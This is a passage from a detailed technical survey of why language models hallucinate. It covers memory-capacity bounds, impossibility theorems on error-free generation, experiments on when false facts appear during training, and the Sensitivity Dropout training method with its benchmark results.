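| Scores everything at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The model that makes confident errors has by far the lowest loss. Each false statement that it scores at 0.99 adds a lot to its loss, but such statements are rare. Forgetting facts raises the loss more because the model can't distinguish a forgotten fact from any other statement it rejects, so it has to give every rejected statement some probability of being true.

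Guo and Li prove that the best solution always gives every fact the same score x\*, gives a fraction q of the non-facts that score too, and gives the rest zero. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so the memory budget alone determines q. The model can't reduce the loss further by slightly lowering the scores of the non-facts that get x\*, because it has no memory left to distinguish them from facts.

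For the same reason, a confidence threshold applied afterwards doesn't help. Any cut-off strict enough to reject these false statements also rejects every fact.

The shared score depends on the training mix, though. If training included all 364 wrong dates for every right one, loss would be lowest when the right date and the 3.6 wrong dates accepted with it each scored about 0.22. So the theorem establishes that some falsehoods become indistinguishable from facts, but they get high confidence only if training puts enough weight on recalling facts compared with rejecting falsehoods.

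### Experiments with too many facts

Guo and Li tested the prediction by training very small transformers from scratch on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, which stood in for facts. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. At each step they were trained on all the true strings and an equal number of fresh false ones. As predicted, some false strings scored in the same high range as the true ones. To separate true strings from false ones, the models used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their level of error. When Guo and Li gave more weight to the true strings, recall improved but false acceptances rose sharply, and they advise emphasizing the rejection of falsehoods.

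The models in these experiments were severely short of memory. In one series, the scores carried 1.8 bits per fact, and the minimum was 1.6. By the formula, a model with 1.6 bits per fact has to accept about a third of all false strings.

In a second set of experiments, Guo and Li froze Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, and trained an add-on of about 100,000 or 200,000 parameters to recognise 10,000 facts. The facts were random 13-digit IDs in some runs and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, in others. The real ISBNs were mixed with false ones that had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. All twelve runs came within 14–22% of the minimum, and the ISBN runs did no better than the random ones. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't reduce the memory needed. The larger add-on stored only about 3.5 bits per fact, while recognising the IDs perfectly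 would take 31.

Both sets of experiments trained models to label statements as true or false. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) study the more common case, where people ask a model a question. If each question has K equally likely answers, storing one answer exactly takes log₂ K bits. With ten possible answers that is 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold 48 facts. If a model with 160 bits is given 96 facts, stores 48 exactly and guesses the rest, it gets 45% wrong. Their bound allows an error rate as low as 26%, but here too the model can only reach the lowest rate by storing every fact imprecisely, so that any answer may be wrong.

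Wang and colleagues combine this with the statistical argument. Their lower bound on the error rate has one term for facts the model saw but stored imprecisely and another for facts it never saw. When they taught Qwen3-8B increasing numbers of random facts through a fixed-size add-on, its errors on those facts increased. They don't present this as a complete theory of hallucination. They also point out that more data doesn't have to do harm when memory is limited, since a model can ignore the facts it has no room for.

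### How much a transformer can store

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much knowledge models can store. In the best-known measurement, from *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented biographies, so that they could calculate exactly how many bits of knowledge the text contained. Regardless of size, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after seeing it 100 times.

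At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. *How much can language models memorize?* (2026) later studied hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Such figures are upper limits, and real training can fall far below them. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful passage, much as a web page might begin with its domain name, reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold, even though the model was never told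 what the marker meant.

### Rules and facts compete for memory

A language model also has to store grammar, arithmetic and everything else it learns. Guo and Li argue that random facts get whatever capacity is left. A grammatical rule improves predictions on nearly every page, while one person's birthday improves them on only a few, so training reduces the loss faster by learning the rule first. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues on 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, reached about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters got nearly all of them wrong, though its sentences were fluent and grammatical.

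Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, turn this competition into a formula. They split what a model retains from its training data into three parts: general rules, facts that don't follow from the rules ("atomic" facts), and a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. If the model recalls all n atomic facts, and β is the share of false statements it accepts, then

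C_rule + C_gen + n log(1/β) ≤ C.

C is the total memory, C_rule is the memory used for rules, and C_gen is the minimum needed to remember the particular examples. The last term on the left is the Bloom-filter cost again. For example, a model with 1 million bits for 100,000 facts has 10 bits per fact and can keep β down to 0.1%. If rules take up 300,000 of those bits, 7 bits per fact remain, and β rises to at least 0.8%.

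Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest the same thing. They trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on an invented network of relations. One rule might be that a father's mother is a grandmother, so that two atomic facts (Alice's father is Bob, and Bob's mother is Carol) yield a third. They kept the number of atomic facts at 24,704 and raised the number of rules from 16 to 256 and then to 6,400. They set the acceptance threshold low enough that every true fact passed, then counted how many false statements also passed. At a given size, models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more falsehoods than those with fewer rules, and larger models were less affected. Xu and colleagues call this qualitative evidence because they didn't measure how much memory went to rules and how much to facts.

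The effect is easy to see in a tiny model. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) found that a transformer with about 6,000 parameters could learn 50 capital cities perfectly. When it had to learn single-digit arithmetic at the same time, its recall of the capitals fell to 87.6%. A model with about 2,000 parameters recalled only 8.2% of the capitals, even without the arithmetic.

Unlike arbitrary facts, rules can also save memory. Once a model has learned the rule about grandmothers, it doesn't need to store who each person's grandmother is. Wang and colleagues include this in their theory, where one stored fact can answer several questions. Learning a rule saves memory overall if the rule takes less room than the facts it makes redundant.

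### Do large models run out of room?

Even a 7-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than the current best, could hold 1.4 billion facts in its 14 billion bits, at 10 bits per fact. This assumes that the model stores nothing else and that each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, but the facts that models most often get wrong are rare ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database.

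Li's own results suggest that size still limits what real models know. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity rose with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. We would expect this if better training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. The correlation probably overstates the effect of size, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours larger models. Larger models may also have done better because they were trained on more data.

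The main evidence against a shortage of room comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It first gave each model the passage leading up to a fact, typically about 100 words, and checked whether the model could supply the missing detail. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could do so for 95–98% of the facts. The study then asked about the same facts without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions (which club a band first played at, and which band first played at that club). When they answered without writing out any reasoning first, the same models failed on 25–33% of the facts. When allowed to reason, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

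For these facts, the information was mostly in the weights, but the models had trouble recalling it. Calderon and colleagues conclude that further gains may depend less on scale than on better use of what models already store. That would shift much of the work from pretraining to post-training. But developers are especially likely to include Wikipedia in training data and repeat it, so the result doesn't show that models have room for facts that appear on one obscure page. Poor recall and imprecise storage are also harder to tell apart than the image of lost keys suggests, because the two tests differ in difficulty. A long passage narrows down the possible answers, so a fact stored in too few bits might pass the first test and fail the second.

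The theorem carries over to large models only in part. Its lower limit on memory applies to any system that accepts some statements and rejects others, regardless of how it was trained. But the claim that confident error is the *best* policy assumes that the model learns from statements labelled true or false, and ordinary pretraining supplies no labelled falsehoods. Guo and Li give good reasons to think that a large model devotes few bits to each rare fact, but they didn't measure how many in a large model. Without that number, the formula can't predict how often a given chatbot will be wrong.

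### Making more room, or needing less

If memory is the bottleneck, a developer can give more of it to facts. Each extra bit per fact halves the share of falsehoods that the model has to accept. The extra bits could come from a larger model, more exposures to each fact or marking the reliable sources, as in the junk-text experiment. Guo and Li also see a case for further training on the facts themselves, which would push the model to give them more memory. On this account, learning more facts and recognising falsehoods use the same limited memory, so new facts can make a model worse at rejecting errors unless its memory grows too.

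The developer can instead have the model store fewer facts, for example by pruning the corpus. Suppose a model with 6.6 bits per fact learns only half of them. Each then gets 13.3 bits, and the share of falsehoods it accepts falls from 1% to 0.01%. Doing this after training is much less effective. If a finished model scores its false positives exactly like facts, it can only refuse at random, so giving up half of the facts only halves false acceptances, to 0.5%. This is an argument for acting during pretraining. However, the model can't answer questions about the facts it left out. Log-loss on the full set of facts also favors storing more of them, as the table of penalties showed, so the developer would have to change the data or the objective.

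The remaining option is to keep facts outside the weights, in a database or document collection that the model consults. Guo and Li, and Xu and colleagues, point out that their limits on memory then no longer apply. Developers usually add such a store to a finished model, but they can also pretrain a model to rely on one, which leaves more of its parameters for rules.

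## Has a hallucination-free model been proved impossible?

The calibration and memory arguments establish minimum error rates under particular conditions. Other results are often cited as proof that no language model can be free of hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, concludes that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible", however large or well trained they are. If such models were impossible in the ordinary sense, no change to pretraining could eliminate hallucination.

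Yet a program that never hallucinates is easy to describe. Kalai and colleagues suggest one made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It looks up "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", works out "3 + 8", and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors as long as the database is correct. The impossibility theorems don't contradict this, because they rule out something more specific.

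### A world built to contradict the model

The best-known theorem comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a "formal world" by a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates with respect to f unless, at some stage of its training, it matches f on all of the infinitely many inputs. Taken literally, this definition makes even "I don't know" a hallucination whenever f gives some other answer, although Xu and colleagues also write that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

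The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Write the models in rows and the questions in columns, and fill in each model's answers:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 6 | **2** | 8 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 3 | **5** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 6 |

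We can now define each correct answer as one more than the bold number above it. Model 0 is then wrong on question 0, Model 1 on question 1, and so on down an infinite list. More training doesn't help, because every stage of every model's training has its own row. The list can contain any set of models that a computer program could write out one after another. According to Xu and colleagues, such a list can include all existing language models.

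A small change to the argument shows that each model makes infinitely many errors. Each correct answer must now differ from every number in its column down to and including the bold one, so the answer to question 2 can't be 1, 8 or 5. Model 0 is then wrong on every question, Model 1 on every question from question 1 onwards, and Model 2 on every question from question 2 onwards.

The theorem therefore proves that a model fails on infinitely many inputs, but it doesn't establish how often anyone would ask about them. The proof also produces these errors by defining the truth to contradict the models' answers. The same reasoning gives no reason to distrust a calculator, even though a calculator answers sums it has never seen and so must hallucinate in some formal world, such as one in which 3 + 8 isn't 11.

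Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world because the formal world is part of it. This step is weak because they prove that no training procedure succeeds for every possible f, but a developer needs one that works for the facts of this world.

Xu and colleagues have a better case for tasks that are also hard in the real world. Listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet means writing 2ⁿ strings, which takes too long for any existing model once n is large. No program can decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. But looking up a birthday takes almost no computation, and they acknowledge that their theorem doesn't account for errors on problems a model can compute. They also say it doesn't apply when a model gets information about f from outside its training examples, such as from a database.

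### The price of never being wrong

A model can abstain on the questions that are too hard for it. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, uses standard results in computability theory to show a limit of this approach. In a sufficiently rich formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a refutation, and some have neither. No program that always replies in a finite time can answer "yes" to every provable statement, answer "no" to every refutable one, and abstain on the rest. To avoid errors, a program that always replies must also abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes.

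The program can't always determine which statements are unsettled. It could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and reply when it finds either. That would give the correct answer for every settled statement, but the search would never end for an unsettled one.

This limit does not apply to some simpler subjects, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication and has a procedure that answers every question correctly. Xu and colleagues still list Presburger arithmetic as prone to hallucination, because the time needed to answer grows doubly exponentially with the length of the question. The two claims are compatible because a program can answer every question correctly only if it is given enough time, and a faster program must abstain or make mistakes on some long questions. Imamura notes that none of these results estimates how often a deployed model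 hallucinates.

### Infinitely many errors, almost never

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still have a tiny error rate. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and all the others incorrectly fails on infinitely many questions, but users see an error only about once in a million questions.

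Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. They first strengthen the negative result by constructing a single set of correct answers on which every computer program fails infinitely often. They then prove that, even for this set, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. The method needs enough training examples, all with acceptable answers, and the questions in them must come from the same distribution as users' later questions.

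The training method in the proof is rote memorisation. The program stores the answers to all the short questions it has seen and returns an empty reply to anything else. With enough data, it has seen nearly every question that people ask. This agrees with the statistical argument about missing facts, because hardly any facts are missing from such a corpus. If an empty reply counts as "I don't know", the program never hallucinates even with little data, much like the database that Kalai and colleagues describe.

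A guarantee for questions of up to 20 characters needs more training examples than there are possible strings of that length, which is about 4 × 10²⁸ with 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the data needed grows exponentially with question length under any training method. They don't think practical models need so much data, since real language has patterns to exploit. Their theorem gives a good reason to doubt that diagonalisation explains everyday hallucinations, but it doesn't show that a corpus of realistic size would make them rare.

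### Validity against breadth

Memorisers avoid errors by never producing anything new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask whether an algorithm can produce new statements without errors after seeing only correct examples. In their model, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements about some subject. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually including every one. After each example, the algorithm must output a string the adversary hasn't shown yet. It gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct. It succeeds if, after some finite time, all its outputs belong to the hidden language.

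The main result is that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of languages, meaning a list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list is infinite. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had earlier shown that, for most such lists, no algorithm can work out which language the adversary picked.

The algorithm does this by keeping a candidate language only if it fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits. Each kept candidate therefore lies inside the one before it. After a finite number of examples, the hidden language is always among those kept. From then on, the last kept candidate the algorithm has found is either the hidden language or a part of it, so any new string from that candidate is correct. But the algorithm never identifies which candidate is the hidden language, and it may generate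 from an ever smaller part of that language.

A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose the hidden set is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards, and the adversary has shown −1, 0, 1 and 2. A generator that outputs only 3, 4, 5 and so on is never wrong, because every set that fits the examples contains all the larger numbers. But it never outputs −2, even if the hidden set is all the integers. A generator that does output −2 is wrong if the set starts at −1.

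No strategy avoids this. Suppose a generator always settles on exactly the right range of outputs. The adversary shows −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's range is "−1 and up", which must happen because that could be the hidden set. The adversary then reveals −2 and continues upwards until the range is "−2 and up", then reveals −3, and so on. Continued forever, this process reveals every integer, so the hidden set is all the integers. But the generator keeps returning to a smaller set, so it never settles on the right one.

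Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a general version for randomly drawn examples. If no algorithm can identify the hidden language from examples alone, then no algorithm in a broad class, which includes models that write one token at a time, can achieve both validity and breadth. A model fails validity if it gives any probability, however small, to even one invalid string, and it fails breadth if it gives zero probability to even one valid string that it hasn't seen. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, Charikar and Pabbaraju later extended the result to all algorithms.

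The theorem also assumes that the algorithm sees only correct examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that an algorithm that also sees labelled examples of invalid strings can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list. In the integer example, the generator can assume that the set contains all the integers until it sees a number labelled as wrong. The researchers take this result as evidence for the value of human feedback in post-training. But the result doesn't depend on when the labels arrive, so labelled falsehoods during pretraining would in principle work too.

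### How much breadth, and at what error rate?

Real models don't need full breadth, and users can tolerate occasional errors, so newer work studies how much breadth and accuracy are possible together. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that makes only finitely many errors on any countable list of languages and still covers at least half of the hidden language. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it isn't allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which could make up the other half. This makes the trade-off look much milder than the all-or-nothing theorem suggests.

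Panigrahi and colleagues then allow errors to continue forever at a limited rate. For any rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages on which that rate is the lowest any algorithm can achieve. On another collection, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. These theorems rule out error rates below a certain level, but only for uncountable collections. Any collection of languages that computer programs can describe is countable, so these limits probably do not apply to the facts people ask about.

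They also point out that repetition can make an error rate misleading. If a model repeats one true statement 90 times and makes ten different false ones, only 10% of its outputs are wrong, but ten of its eleven distinct statements are false. They therefore prove similar results for algorithms that are not allowed to repeat themselves.

Breadth is harder if the model must also produce the most important statements promptly. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) again finds strong impossibility results for error-free generation under this requirement, but it shows that timely breadth is possible if the model is allowed a limited rate of errors. On this account, a model must sometimes hallucinate to cover a subject promptly, though the rate can be low.

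### What each result forbids

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A model that is right on every input in every computable world | No errors on any finite set of questions in this world, or a very low error rate overall |
| Imamura | A program that always replies, never errs and answers every question that a rich formal theory settles | No errors, with more abstention |
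| Kalavasis and colleagues | No errors together with full breadth, from correct examples alone | No errors with partial breadth, or full breadth with labelled falsehoods |
| Kalai and colleagues | A low error rate in a calibrated base model, on arbitrary facts that the corpus often lacks | No errors in a model that isn't calibrated |
| Guo and Li | An error rate below the limit set by memory, if the model accepts every fact | Fewer errors with more memory, fewer facts or an external store |

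Kalai and colleagues write that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". This is slightly too broad, because their theorem also assumes that the base model is calibrated. The bound would not apply to a model pretrained to abstain more often than its corpus does, just as it does not apply to the program with the database and calculator.

Only the calibration and memory results quantify the errors to expect from a model that learns ordinary facts, and both figures depend on choices developers make before or during pretraining.

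## When during training do hallucinations appear, and can training be made steadier?

The theorems describe a finished model. They don't show when during training the errors appear, or whether a developer could avoid some of them by stopping earlier, changing the order of the data or damping the changes inside the model. To find out, researchers have to test a model repeatedly as it trains, and they have to know exactly which facts it has seen.

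In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues invented a population of people, usually 64,000, and gave each one a unique name and six facts: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. They drew the facts at random, so knowing one didn't help predict another. Then they trained a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters (not counting those that represent individual tokens) on short biographies of these people. A program generated each biography afresh by picking one of 20 wordings for each fact and shuffling the sentences. For each person, they kept back five more wordings per fact for testing, so the model couldn't do well by reproducing a sentence from training. In a standard run of 16,000 steps, the model was trained on about 32 biographies of each person.

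### Three phases of learning

Zucchet and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss only on tokens that state a fact. The data include 200 universities, so a model with no information about a person can do no better than assign each university a probability of 1/200, which gives a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. A lower loss means that the model has learned something about particular people.

The model reached the reference level very quickly, by learning which answers were possible and how common they were. The loss then barely moved for a long stretch, and the model got almost no facts right. It started to connect names with facts only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, with models of up to about 400 million parameters, and with a recurrent design in place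 of the transformer's attention.

Attention is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words influence the next prediction. To recall where James Frida Zhu studied, the model has to attend to the name. Early in training, it relies instead on phrases like "received their education in", which show only that a university comes next. Until the model uses the name, corrections from wrong guesses mostly don't reach the part of the network that could store a fact about Zhu.

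Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by saving one model's attention patterns at different points in training and imposing them on a second model trained from scratch. The second model had no plateau when given patterns from after the first model's plateau. When given patterns from step 500 or 1,000, it learned more slowly than with patterns from an untrained model, presumably because the first model had by then learned to attend to the wrong words.

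### Confident errors arrive with the first knowledge

The model also answered questions about 16,000 people who never appeared in its training data. The best average loss it can expect on these questions is the reference level, about 5.3. If it gives one university a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 199, it will be wrong 199 times out of 200, and its average loss will rise to about 7.6. A loss above the reference level is therefore a sign of confident error.

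The loss on strangers rose above that level shortly after the plateau ended, just as the model began to learn about the people in its data. So there was no stage at which it could recall many facts without also producing false ones. Stopping training early enough to avoid the confident errors would leave a model that had learned almost no facts.

These errors are worse than the theorem of Kalai and Vempala requires. A calibrated model would also nearly always guess an unfamiliar person's university wrong, but with low confidence, whereas this model was overconfident. One likely reason is that training only encourages calibration on the training text. After the first few thousand steps, nearly every biography in this experiment was about someone who had already appeared in training, so overconfidence about new people added almost nothing to the training loss. This can't be the whole explanation,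 though. It implies that introducing new people throughout training, as real corpora do, should help, but Zucchet and colleagues report that gradually enlarging the population made no significant difference to these measures.

The model was less confident about people who were not in its training data than about people who were, so its confidence could still help to detect hallucinations "to some extent". Zucchet and colleagues suspect that this gap would narrow if the same network had to store facts about more people, because the stored names would become harder to tell apart. That would fit Guo and Li's memory argument, but Zucchet and colleagues left the question for future work and call their study of hallucination preliminary.

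### Uneven data and a warm-up

Since the plateau depends on how often each person comes up, Zucchet and colleagues tried making some people much more common than others. They set the probability of the i-th person to be proportional to

i^(−α).

With α = 0, every person appears equally often. With α = 1, the most common person appears 10,000 times as often as the 10,000th, and with α = 0.7, about 630 times as often. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population.

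Uneven data helps because the model can learn to look up facts by name from a small group of people who appear often, then apply that ability to everyone else. Later in training, however, it learns slowly about the rare people, who are the great majority, because each has fewer biographies. If α is too high, the model also overfits to the people who appear most often. More uneven data therefore helped mainly when the population was large or the training short, because the plateau then took up more of the run.

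A warm-up avoids this trade-off. The model first trains on a small group, and once it has learned how to look facts up, it trains on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way got 94.92% of the facts right. To test whether training on fewer people would work as well, Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on only 83,000. It got 97.72% of the facts about those people right, but only 63.26% of the facts about all 128,000, because it was not trained on the rest.

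This is a large gain from changing only the order of the data. The warm-up helps the model learn more, so it has fewer gaps to fill with guesses, but there is no evidence that it makes the model more cautious about the gaps that remain. The benefit for real pretraining is also hard to predict. Ordinary text already mentions a few famous people far more often than everyone else, so developers may be getting much of the benefit without a deliberate warm-up.

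Zucchet and colleagues trained only on biographies, but real corpora consist mostly of other text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. Learning was abrupt here too. The amount learned from the biographies jumped once a model was large enough, and a smaller model was enough when biographies made up more of the mix. When their share was low, longer training barely helped. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar jump as the share increased. The cause may differ from that of the plateau, but in both cases a model can be trained on biographies for a long time without learning anything about the people in them.

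Other laboratories have produced less evidence about hallucination than about the phases of learning. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports similar stages of learning in its own artificial data. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues set AI agents 310 exercises, each giving them an hour and part of one graphics processor to reproduce a published result. One of these results is the figure on hallucination and forgetting by Zucchet and colleagues. The experiment is small enough to run within those limits, but its inclusion isn't evidence that it replicates.

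### What happens when new people come later

Training a model on unfamiliar people to stop it inventing facts about them can damage its knowledge of people it learned about earlier. Zucchet and colleagues took a model trained on biographies of 64,000 people and continued training it on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when they added more new people. With much longer training, the model did begin to learn about the new people.

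Part of the problem is that the model starts out overconfident in wrong answers about each new person. It has to unlearn these before it can learn the right ones, and the corrections damage what it had already learned. Mixing biographies of the original people back into training helped the model recover some of the lost knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop.

The damage seems to be in the stored facts. The attention patterns hardly changed during this extra training, so the model could still look up a name. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention that had learned to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. Some of the old knowledge survived even when the loss had returned almost to the reference level.

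Further training on people already in the model's data did no such harm. In one test, a model recalled about half of the facts on 120,000 people who had been rare in its original data, and more training on them raised that to nearly 70%. So a developer who wants a model to learn some obscure facts has a reason to include them in pretraining, even if only a few times, and to reinforce them later. This evidence comes from a small model trained on artificial data, which changed much more drastically than a large model's data normally would. Zucchet and colleagues make the same point when they compare their results with an earlier study by Chang and colleagues, who inserted new facts into the training of a real language model and saw milder forgetting.

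### Do hallucinations settle down as training continues?

In the biography experiment, the model's knowledge of the people in its data grew steadily after the plateau. Results from models trained on real text look much less steady. In *Hallucination Detox*, Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia models, a family of open base models whose developers published snapshots ("checkpoints") from throughout pretraining. They tested eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints each.

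Mohammadzadeh and colleagues' tests included SelfCheckGPT, which measures how much a model contradicts itself, HaluEval, a question-answering benchmark for hallucination, and a summarization test. Scores rose and fell between the first checkpoint and the last. On question answering, the models matched the reference answers best at some earlier checkpoints rather than at the last one. Larger models were hardly more self-consistent than small ones, and on the other tests the gains from size shrank as the models grew. The researchers conclude that a developer can't rely on training loss alone to decide when to stop training.

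Some of this movement may come from the tests rather than the models. Pythia models are weak by current standards. After some further training, the version with 1 billion parameters still had a HaluEval accuracy below 2%, and when scores are that low, small changes can look like a trend. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) supports the broader point that loss can fall without truthfulness improving. It describes transformers with 6 to 24 layers, trained from scratch on stories that encode a network of relations. Their loss fell as expected, but they still took shortcuts through the network of relations, skipping the links that connect its parts.

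In an earlier version of their paper, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues say that research has concentrated on detecting and correcting hallucinations after the fact, and they see the neglect of training as a key gap. They describe Sensitivity Dropout (SenD) as the first method to address hallucinations during training. That is debatable, since Cohen and colleagues proposed their "I don't know" token in the same year, but few researchers had tried.

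### How Sensitivity Dropout works

Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. SenD instead switches off the features that change most from one checkpoint to the next, on the theory that these cause the unstable answers.

The developer sets aside some texts for tracking and trains on the rest. At each checkpoint, the model reads the tracking texts, and the program records the activity in its next-to-last layer. For each text, it averages this activity over all tokens, and then averages the result with the activity at the last token. This produces one number per feature. After three checkpoints, each feature i gets a variability score:

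V_i = Var(e_i) × Σ |e_i(t) − e_i(t−1)|.

Here e_i(t) is the value of the feature at checkpoint t, and Var is its variance. A feature with the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 has changes of 0.7 and 0.8 and a variance of about 0.13, so its score is about 0.19. A feature that goes from 0.50 to 0.52 to 0.51 scores about 0.000002. The program averages each feature's scores over the tracking texts, switches off the 20% of features with the highest averages for the next three checkpoints, then repeats the process. According to an appendix, the share was 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model they trained, because a larger model seemed to need more.

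SenD measures progress with EigenScore, a detection method by Chen and colleagues. The model answers the same prompt about ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. EigenScore represents each answer as a vector of numbers taken from inside the model, and answers with similar meanings should have similar vectors. It then measures how far the vectors spread out in each of several directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix) and averages the logarithms of these spreads. Answers that conflict therefore get a higher score than answers that agree.

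Computing EigenScore exactly becomes slow for large models, because doubling the width of the matrix multiplies the work by about eight. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues devised an approximation, Efficient EigenScore, which multiplies the matrix by random vectors and uses the results to estimate the average logarithm of the eigenvalues without computing each one. With this method, doubling the width multiplies the work by about four. On the largest matrix they tried, the approximation took about 4 seconds and the exact calculation about 7. Efficient EigenScore has a different scale, from −1 to 1, but over a training run it rose and fell almost exactly as EigenScore did.

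Before using SenD in training, the researchers tested whether the unstable features mattered by switching off the most variable 10% in finished Pythia models. This lowered EigenScore much more than switching off a random 10%, and the drop was largest on texts where the model tended to hallucinate. The result suggests that these features matter, but the test may be partly circular. EigenScore measures the spread between answers in the same layer from which the features were removed, and features that vary widely between checkpoints may also vary widely between answers. Removing them could reduce the spread without making any answer more accurate.

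### Results for Llama 3.1 8B

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues then continued training Pythia 1B and two Llama models with and without SenD, on four kinds of data. In every case, the model trained with SenD ended with a lower Efficient EigenScore than the one trained without it. They note that Llama 3.1 8B's score rose during training with or without SenD.

The tests of factual accuracy are more informative. FActScore splits a long answer into short claims and calculates the share that a reference source supports. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues ran FActScore and HaluEval only on models they had trained on HELM, a dataset of Wikipedia text. They did so partly because HELM resembles the material in the tests, which gives SenD favourable conditions.

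| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Wikipedia text | Normal training | SenD |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| FActScore with retrieval | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| HaluEval (accuracy, correctness and exact match, in that order) | 0.74, 0.98, 0.75 | the same three scores |

A five-point rise in FActScore would be worth having, although 56% of the claims still lack support. The ten-point gain with retrieval is harder to interpret, because retrieval added only one point to the normally trained Llama model, yet raised a normally trained Pythia 1B from 0.05 to 0.25. If something limited retrieval in the normal Llama model, the comparison makes SenD look better than it is. For the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, SenD raised FActScore from 0.30 to 0.35 without retrieval, but with retrieval both versions scored 0.40. HaluEval, the other hallucination test, showed no difference for Llama 3.1 8B.

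Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also checked whether SenD had side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Both offer four options, so random guessing scores about 0.25. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so lower values mean more confidence. Each cell shows the result for normal training first, then for SenD.

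| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on | MMLU | HellaSwag | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.95 → 0.79 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.33 → 0.32 |
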